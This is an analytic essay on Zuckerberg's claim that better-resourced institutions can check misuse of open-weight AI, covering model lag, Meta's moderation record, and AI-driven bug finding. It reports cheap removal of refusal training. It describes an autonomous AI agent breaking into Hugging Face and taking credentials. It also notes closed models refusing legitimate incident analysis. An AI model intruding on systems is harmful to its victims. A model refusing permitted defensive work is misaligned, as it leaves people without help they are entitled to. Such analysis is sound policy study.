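# Zuckerberg's argument that large institutions with stronger AI can check the misuse of open models

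## What Zuckerberg said in 2024 and how he revised it by 2026

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight AI model, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot then recall the model or see what people do with it, and users can remove the safety training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, so the developer can monitor use and cut off anyone who abuses it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argues that powerful open-weight models are still safe enough to release because governments and large companies will run more AI than criminals can, and so will keep the criminals in check. He calls such models "open source", a label that others dispute, mostly because Meta's licences restrict what users may do.

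### The interview of April 2024

Zuckerberg gave the first version of the argument in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Meta released the first of its Llama 3 open-weight models the same day. Zuckerberg began by saying that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built, and that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. When Patel asked what such a change might look like, Zuckerberg would not name one in the abstract. His test was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate.

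Patel objected that the mitigations could be removed from an open model. Developers install refusals largely by fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, and anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. He thought models at the time were about as useful to a would-be attacker as a Google search, but he asked what would happen if a later model could look at an attacker's Petri dish and explain why the smallpox sample had not grown and what to change. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available means, such as a search engine. Zuckerberg accepted the point about fine-tuning. He said most people would use the model as it came, but some would act in bad faith and try to strip the protections out, and added, "I do think that's an issue."

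Zuckerberg did not say what he would do about the smallpox sample. Instead, he warned that one institution might have an AI "way more powerful than everyone else's AI", a danger he thought people discussed too little. Someone who traveled back a year or two, knowing every security hole found since, could break into almost any computer system, and he thought a very intelligent AI might have a similar advantage. He said society has coped with security holes partly through open-source software, because fixes reach banks, hospitals and governments rather than only one company's products. He was deeply worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and hoped that good open models, if they became the standard, would keep "a much more even and balanced playing field".

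Patel found that plausible but asked how the existence of open models elsewhere would stop somebody with a bioweapon, and whether the rest of the world would just develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg returned to software, where he said an attacker with a weaker AI "will succeed less" against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked what would happen if bioweapons weren't like that, and Zuckerberg replied, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that." He thought it made sense that the people most worried about AI focus on biology. He mentioned one precaution, leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training, and accepted that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if no other AI balanced them.

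For the example Patel had raised, Zuckerberg offered only the hope of a counterweight. Even for software, he claimed only that attackers would succeed less often. A bank can tolerate an occasional successful attack, but a successful attack with smallpox would be a catastrophe. He also asked, about a minute apart, for a level playing field and for defenders to have stronger AI than attackers, and these two requests are in some tension.

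### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg talked to Patel about stronger and weaker AI. The wording about institutions with more compute (the processing power used to train or run AI models) comes from a letter he published three months later, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. It accompanied Llama 3.1, Meta's next set of open-weight models.

In the letter, he separates unintentional harm, such as a model giving bad health advice, from intentional harm, where someone uses a model to do damage. He relies on scrutiny to address unintentional harm, because more people can inspect an open system and find its faults. For intentional harm, he first considers uplift. Because models learn from information already on the internet, he asks whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick search would.

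He then distinguishes attackers by size. He writes that individuals and small groups may one day use AI to devise entirely new harms, and that safety will then depend on the balance of power. If AI is widely used, he argues, larger actors can check smaller ones, as he says Meta's own systems do on its social networks. If everyone has "similar generations of models", which open release promotes, governments and institutions with more compute "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". TIME's report on the letter that month paraphrased this as large actors using their AI to "police" less sophisticated ones.

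Zuckerberg treats states such as China separately, because they have vast resources and nobody can count on outspending them. He argues that secrecy would fail against China because its spies are good, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could not prevent the theft. In his view, a world of closed models would therefore leave the best ones to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while start-ups and universities went without. He prefers an open ecosystem in which the leading American companies work closely with their government and its allies to keep a lead. This differs from his argument about large institutions because it does not rely on a defender with more compute.

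In the letter, Zuckerberg also argues openly that releasing Llama is good for Meta's business. He does not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform again, as it has on Apple's phones. He expects outside developers to improve the tools and chips around Llama, to Meta's benefit, and he cites the billions that Meta saved by publishing its data-centre designs. He adds that competition is so close that giving away any one model gives away little advantage. Because Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, he says, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). His argument can be correct even if Meta profits from it, but these reasons can change with the company's business, whatever happens to the risk.

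### The argument in four steps

Put together, the claim about small attackers runs like this:

1. Everyone has similar models.
2. Large institutions have more compute.
3. More compute gives those institutions the stronger AI.
4. The stronger AI stops the attacks that matter.

Zuckerberg argues that open release leads to everyone having similar models. He also makes this a condition ("as long as"), so his argument doesn't cover a world in which the models differ widely. He assumes that governments and large companies have more compute than criminals, which is hard to dispute for a lone attacker or a small gang.

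Zuckerberg asserts that more compute makes for stronger AI but does not explain how. The natural explanation is inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model, because more of it allows more copies or longer reasoning. He did not say this in 2024, and one of his answers to Patel fits poorly with it. Patel had asked whether a country with a lot of compute, such as the United Arab Emirates, could take an open Meta model and make something much smarter out of it. Zuckerberg thought it could only do so up to a point, because the model's architecture set "a fundamental limitation" and the big jumps came with each new generation. He was talking about further training, so his answer does not settle what an institution gains by running the same model longer or in more copies. Still, it suggests that he did not then believe compute could improve a given model very much.

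The last step in Zuckerberg's argument, that the stronger AI stops the attacks that matter, is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending, given what each side spends. He supports it only by analogy, to software security in the interview and to Meta's social networks in the letter. In both cases the defender runs the system under attack and can change it quickly, which nobody can do with a human body. He had admitted to Patel that the analogy might not apply to biology, but he left that reservation out of the letter.

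Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument before Zuckerberg did. In an interview early in 2024, the TIME journalist Billy Perrigo asked him what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate built that goal into an AI. LeCun answered that "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, and compared them to a society's police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that police in the United States have a legal monopoly on force even though many people own very powerful weapons, and Perrigo questioned whether that was going well.

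LeCun replied that guns endangered North Americans far more than AI did, and that what mattered was whether there was any way for AI to go right. This retreats from the claim that good AIs would reliably defeat bad ones, which would be a reason to release a model. The existence of some path to a good outcome is compatible with almost any policy, including keeping the weights closed. His American example suggests a better reply to Perrigo, though he did not press it. A state can keep order without being the only one with weapons if it has far more of them than any criminal. Zuckerberg in effect makes this argument when he emphasizes who has more compute.

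### From open to closed, and partly back

The first public sign of a change came on 30 July 2025, when Zuckerberg published a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan took this as a hint that Meta might scale back its open releases, but recalled that Zuckerberg had reserved the right to do so in a podcast the year before. Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but the letter did not repeat his 2024 argument that institutions with more compute would check bad actors. That omission is a more telling change than the caution, which was not entirely new.

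Meta acted on this on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said on Meta's social network Threads that the Muse family would include new open models in future.

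Zuckerberg returned to the subject at length on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however well designed. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business competition, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

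The passage on misuse restates the 2024 argument with some changes. Zuckerberg writes that law enforcement and the military already have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals. With AI, he says, they will also have more compute, which will let them get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". This explains how more compute leads to stronger AI, which he had not explained in the letter. He adds that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well". In 2024 he expected the check on bad actors to work as long as everyone had similar models. Now defenders may also need better models, which somebody has to withhold from the public, at least for a while. For instance, he proposes that laboratories give the government access to models before their training is complete. On biological risk, he asks for "additional humility".

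In the letter Zuckerberg predicted that institutions would be able to check bad actors, but in the essay he writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", which is closer to a requirement that society has to keep meeting. That requirement also has to fit with his larger thesis that the balance ought to favour individuals over institutions. He acknowledges the difficulty, describing a constant tension in democracy between wanting freedom and wanting a government that can keep people safe. He does not say how much more AI the police should have than everyone else.

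Further on, Zuckerberg describes a case where having the most compute would not be enough. An AI that improved its own efficiency might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. He presents this as a danger of self-improving AI, and his remedies are for several labs to reach that stage at about the same time and for people to direct most of the world's compute. But if efficiency can outweigh quantity by that much, the argument that more compute means stronger AI must also assume that the side with less compute does not use it far more efficiently.

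In the essay he also promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", and gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Meta released the first, Muse Glimmer, the same day. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, described it as a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, which Meta had trained by distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. Meta said then that it also planned to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

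Meta released two newer models before it published the weights it had promised. Muse Spark 1.3 came out at the start of September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it presented as a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was again silent about the weights. Three days after that report, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) identifies as the promised version 1.2.

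Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model had extra safety training because its weights would be public, and it met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework. The extra training may make misuse harder, but it does not answer Patel's 2024 objection, since people who have the weights can still train the model further.

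Meta's licence has changed with its business. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) points out that companies with revenue above 20 million dollars a month need a separate agreement with Meta before they deploy the model. He adds that the model is not strictly open source because of its acceptable-use policy. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. By setting these conditions, Meta has begun to treat access to its models as something to sell, which Zuckerberg said in 2024 was not its business.

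When Kitson (2026) reviewed the Muse series on 21 October in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, only Glimmer and Muse Spark Open had open weights. Muse Wonder stayed closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's warnings about rivals who keep their most powerful models secret. The contrast is a little unfair, because a closed model that customers can use is not secret. Wang's policy does depart from Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he wanted everyone to have similar models, but it fits well with the essay, in which defenders sometimes have better ones.

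However, Meta's restraint has a limited effect on what an attacker can download. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open as the strongest American open-weight model by some margin, but behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which Chinese companies released in July and August.

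## Whether defenders stay ahead when everyone has similar models

### What extra compute adds to the same model

People who run the same model can get different results from it, because someone with more compute can run more copies at once, let each copy reason for longer, or train the model further.

Running more copies helps most when it is easy to check whether an answer works. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one solution about 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always will. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. Longer reasoning lets a single copy try an approach, notice that it has failed and try something else.

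Further training to remove a model's refusals costs much less than training to add skills. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, who said its work showed that anyone could strip the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in minutes for 50 cents. At that price, an institution's larger budget gives it no advantage in removing refusals, which is the further training attackers need most.

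How much a lead in compute helps depends on how quickly a model's success rate rises with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in inference compute adds 10 percentage points to a model's success rate on some hard task. An institution with a thousand times a gang's compute would then succeed 30 points more often with the same model. For example, it might succeed 70% of the time while the gang succeeds 40% of the time. A model that scored 20 points higher with the same compute would help as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, and if only the institution had that model, it would succeed 90% of the time. But if the gang already succeeds 95% of the time, the institution can't be more than 5 points ahead, however much compute it has.

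Lyptus Research has measured something like this for hacking, using 291 tasks. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a task the model can manage, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. Horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so using five times as many tokens raised the horizon about as much as ten months of progress in the models themselves.

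This is good evidence for the third step of Zuckerberg's argument, that more compute gives institutions the stronger AI. In the same study, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and the fivefold increase in tokens was equivalent to more than 5.7 months of progress. But a small gang could also afford ten million tokens. A bank or government benefits from its much larger budget only if success keeps rising well past the point where the gang runs out of money, and a comparison of two modest budgets can't show whether it does.

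An institution also has to divide its compute among all the systems it protects. If a company has a thousand times as much compute as a gang but a thousand systems to protect, it has no more for each system than the gang has for attacking one. The largest owners of compute don't use most of it for defence either. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wants AI companies to devote the "significant majority" of theirs to people's individual goals. So the second step of his argument, that large institutions have more compute, is plainly true of total compute but may be false of the compute each side uses in a particular contest.

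### How abilities spread from large spenders to small ones

Compute also matters in training, because whoever spends most on it tends to get the best models first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which a developer's performance depends on how much it spends and how much performance each dollar buys. Each dollar buys more as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. The cost of training a system to recognize images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

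Rising efficiency lowers the price of any given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the "access effect"), and raises the performance that any given budget will buy (the "performance effect"). Pilz and his co-authors illustrate this with a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain ability, called Capability X. The large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor has a considerably better model. If Capability X is dangerous, the large investor has had time to prepare for its spread.

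That head start could be long. Researchers have estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for that ImageNet score every nine months. If both trends continued, someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget would reach the same score about five and a half years later. This is a rough calculation from image recognition, and language models may follow a different schedule.

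However, in this version of the model, people can use only the AI they train themselves. When a developer publishes the weights of an AI with Capability X, individuals get that capability the same day as everyone else, without paying for training. Pilz and his co-authors recognize this and call such releases irreversible. In their analysis, large investors stay ahead because they have better AI than everyone else, whereas Zuckerberg's 2024 argument starts from the premise that everyone has similar models.

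Pilz and colleagues do support Zuckerberg on one point. As a model approaches the limit of what is useful for a task, further improvement stops helping and smaller spenders catch up. Even then, they suggest, large investors might defend effectively by running more copies of the model or running it faster. Zuckerberg later made a similar argument in his letter, but Pilz and colleagues add that it may fail for abilities that inherently favour the attacker.

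### How far open models trail closed ones

The first step of the argument, that everyone has similar models, was partly a forecast. Zuckerberg's letter predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. If he had been right, attackers could have downloaded the best model in the world.

Open-weight models still trail closed ones. The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, slightly less than the 71 days for Llama 3.1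 on its release in 2024. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

Other methods give similar results. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up.

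The lag is somewhat longer for hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that China's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026).

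A model that is only a few months behind on a general index can be much worse at hacking. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese series, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. That July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model that knows of a security flaw can build a complete working attack on it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. On the invented slope used above, an attacker with Kimi K3 would need about 25,000 times the compute to make up those 44 points. The real slope may be much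 steeper, but comparing the two sides by compute alone would miss a gap of this size.

All these figures measure how long ago the best closed models performed as well as open models do today. They don't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem and also notes that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck on the test. Because companies usually test more closed models than open ones, luck may make closed models look further ahead than they are.

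Still, the methods agree well enough to say that an attacker who relies on open models is three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The models are similar, as Zuckerberg's argument requires, but a gap remains because companies keep their best models closed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) treats the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed systems. It adds that this time matters more when abilities jump, as they did in April 2026 with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models have done little harm since 2024, that is weak evidence for the letter's argument, because defenders have had better models throughout, an advantage Zuckerberg expected to disappear.

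### Meta's record on its own networks

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, Zuckerberg offered Meta's policing of Facebook and its other networks as one precedent for large actors using AI to check small ones. He said Meta had sorted the harmful things people do into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to find each kind.

Zuckerberg distinguished between harms by how much the people behind them adapt. He said hate speech changes little because "people aren't getting better at being racist", so Meta's systems improve faster than the people posting it do. But governments that interfere in elections have cutting-edge technology and learn from each failure, so when Meta blocks one technique, they come back with another. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was "at least winning" it for now. He also admitted that Meta's systems censor some things they should leave alone.

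Meta's enforcement reports largely support Zuckerberg's argument on hate speech. Of the hate speech Facebook removed at the end of 2017, it had found about 24% before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2020, the figure was about 95%. This figure excludes the hate speech Meta missed, but Meta also estimates how often users see hate speech. That estimate fell from 10 or 11 in every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 to 3 a year later. Meta's record on election interference is harder to judge. The company said in December 2022 that it had taken down more than 200 covert influence operations since 2017, but that count doesn't show how many it missed.

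Meta's record on scam advertising is much less flattering. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged higher rates to suspicious advertisers below that threshold, as a deterrent. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive, and said the company fights fraud aggressively.

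Better AI might solve the problem of scams that Meta's systems fail to spot, but it would do much less when those systems flag an advertiser as a probable fraud and Meta keeps taking the money. A high threshold for bans protects honest advertisers from being banned by mistake, but it is harder to justify the revenue limit on those grounds. This matters beyond advertising because Zuckerberg assumes that large institutions will use their stronger AI to protect potential victims, and in this case his own company had a financial reason to hold back.

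### Whether defenders need better models too

Mowshowitz accepts that Meta protects its networks to some extent, but he attributes this to Meta having "better tools than the bad guys". Giving everyone the same models would remove that advantage. He asks why extra inference compute would be decisive instead, and notes that Zuckerberg gives no reason. Zuckerberg's own account supports Mowshowitz on the importance of better tools, since he told Patel that Meta had dealt with misinformation by building AI systems "smarter than the adversarial ones".

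The Lyptus measurement partly answers this objection, since it shows that extra inference compute can help a great deal. Meta can also see activity across billions of accounts and delete what it finds, which an attacker can't do just by downloading a model. Meta would therefore keep some of its advantage if attackers had equally good models. But Mowshowitz is right that the precedent involves a defender with better AI, so it is poor evidence that defenders would cope if both sides had the same models.

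By 2026 Zuckerberg had moved towards this view, adding that defenders would "in some cases" have more advanced models. He now writes that the American government may need "some period of advantage" in using new systems. But he is reluctant to create that period by delaying releases, and warns that America could lose its lead if they are delayed by even a month. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026), he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks".

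This is no longer the argument of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, which relied on everyone having similar models. The letter's argument is still relevant once a model is public and both sides can run it. Even then, defenders would probably have a newer model as well as more compute. That would make their position stronger than the letter claimed, but it would also make it depend on someone keeping the newer model closed.

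Defenders can keep such a lead only if nobody steals the weights, and in his letter Zuckerberg was pessimistic about preventing theft, at least in China's case. Lennart Heim, who helped develop the diffusion model, disagreed in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He argued that thieves keep a stolen model secret so they can exploit it, whereas a public release spreads it around the world, including to non-state attackers. He also thought companies could protect weights more easily than code or research ideas, because a model takes up hundreds of gigabytes and they have a better chance of noticing such a large transfer. Zuckerberg may still be right about Chinese spies, but if China stole a model and kept it secret, the criminals he expects large institutions to hold in check would be no more capable than before.

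Heim nevertheless thought that releasing Llama 3.1 was beneficial, and Mowshowitz called it safe enough and good on balance. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who stresses the importance of openness, had been looking forward to the release. According to Mowshowitz, Critch praised it but warned that the day was approaching when publishing a frontier model would be irresponsible and dangerous. Zuckerberg had told Patel that there might be models he would not release, so the disagreement was largely about when to stop releasing them.

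## Whether stronger AI protects computer systems

Zuckerberg has always been more confident about software than about biology. His August 2026 essay for Meta goes further than the modest claim he made to Patel in 2024. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, all systems would be safer than they are today, because the technology would "help harden and update every system". So far, AI has helped far more with finding weaknesses than with installing updates on people's machines.

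### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Attackers often get into a system through a flaw in its software. To stop them, someone has to find the flaw, write a fix, distribute it, and get it installed on every machine that runs the software. The attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to use it.

AI speeds up the search for flaws most. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Both programs are open source, so the years these flaws went unnoticed count somewhat against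 Zuckerberg's claim that open-source systems are more secure because more people can find their flaws, although the same openness let Anthropic scan the code.

AI can also write fixes, and this goes quickly when the people using it own the code. Anthropic reported in May that businesses had used its Claude Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The volunteers who maintain many open-source programs were slower, taking two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and some asked Anthropic to send reports less quickly. They also have good reason to check AI-written fixes, which can introduce new risks, according to work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode cited in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

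How quickly a fix is installed depends mostly on people and equipment. A company that runs its own servers can often install one the same day. A hospital may have to take a scanner out of use first, and a factory may depend on machines whose manufacturer stopped issuing fixes years ago. A fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger for a while. Partly for this reason, software companies usually wait about 45 days after a fix comes out before publishing the details.

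An invented example shows how much depends on the last few fixes. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and for each one the attacker has a 5% chance of finding it and the defender has a 95% chance of having fixed it. If the two sides' finds are independent, the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw unfixed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Over 100 flaws, the attacker's chance of having at least one way in is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. If the defender's chance of having fixed each flaw rises to 99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

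These figures are too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, the defender has already found every flaw the attacker will find, and the attacker gets nothing. A defender who can run the attackers' model knows roughly what they will discover. This is a good reason to want both sides to have similar models, and Zuckerberg could have used it in 2024. But it helps only once the defender has installed the fixes. If the defender has found every flaw the attacker will find but installed only half of the fixes, the attacker still has a way in about 92% of the time.

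Some evidence suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a flaw in its Firefox browser that had been found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries against Firefox were then withdrawn, which suggests that several contestants had been relying on that flaw. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted more than 1,600 duplicates among the flaws Anthropic had reported or planned to report. VulnCheck thinks other people had found these flaws first, though some of the duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeats.

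### When both sides search harder

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence can also speed up attacks, so both sides could improve at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this situation in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, using contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning. In their simple models of a ground invasion and of a cyberattack that uses undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

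The system with 100 flaws shows why. Suppose both sides search equally hard and independently, and the defender instantly fixes whatever it finds. If each side finds 1% of the flaws, the attacker has on average about one that the defender has missed. If each finds half, the attacker has an average of 25. At 99%, the average is about one again, and at 99.9% the attacker has none about nine times out of ten. As both sides find more flaws, the number the attacker can use rises at first, because the defender has missed most of what the attacker finds, then falls as the defender fixes nearly all of them.

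A defender who can outspend the attacker becomes safe sooner. If the defender finds 99.9% of the flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of finding a way in. This is probably the best argument for Zuckerberg's view that more compute will protect large institutions.

However, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies this theory to organisations that lag behind in security, notes that the number of flaws is finite only if the system doesn't change. Companies keep changing their software, and each change can add flaws. The paper also finds that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. If attackers are short of labour rather than flaws, AI can hurt a slow organisation without discovering new flaws, by letting attackers target more of those the organisation has left open.

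### What defenders did with early access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and later invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the expansion of OpenAI's restricted programme, and The Decoder reported that more than 25 security firms and several governments had joined. Both programmes give defenders a better model than attackers have, so they are a better test of Zuckerberg's 2026 position than of his 2024 letter.

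The defenders found many flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions before. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had by October counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that Project Glasswing found between April and July. That count does not show how many flaws the partners fixed.

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws it reports in open-source software and the patches it knows of. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible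 flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace.

The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent more than half of those reports to maintainers without an independent check, and some will be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 of these reports, according to VulnCheck. Severity ratings were also inflated. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. However, VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemised ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard.

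More help with writing fixes seems to raise the share of flaws that get fixed. In an OpenAI-backed project, the security firm Trail of Bits reports flaws in open-source software and supplies fixes. By August it had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, about 23%, nearly twice Anthropic's share, and another 213 fixes were awaiting approval. The comparison is rough because the two programmes cover different software and count flaws differently. Still, it fits Anthropic's account that the delay comes from the human work involved, not from the search for flaws.

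Defenders have limited time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. With that lag, the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April would be available to download between August and November. At the start of November, about seven in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

The head start may also have been smaller than Anthropic believed. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. If Schneier is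 right, attackers did not have to wait for open models to catch up.

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, and by November it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Perhaps defenders fixed the others in time, or attackers had easier ways in. The count leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

Criminals' use of open-weight models is even harder to measure. When someone runs a model on their own machine, the developer can't see how it is used, and the victim of an attack usually can't tell which model was behind it. A lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals get little from open models. Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data, had this difficulty in July.

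### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and spread through several of them over a weekend. The agent had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with public models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or whether the agent ran on an open or closed model.

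An AI-based monitoring system had helped the company notice the break-in. To work out what had happened, its staff first tried leading closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the analysis. The staff then ran AI agents on their own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. The agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a task that would usually take days, and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company.

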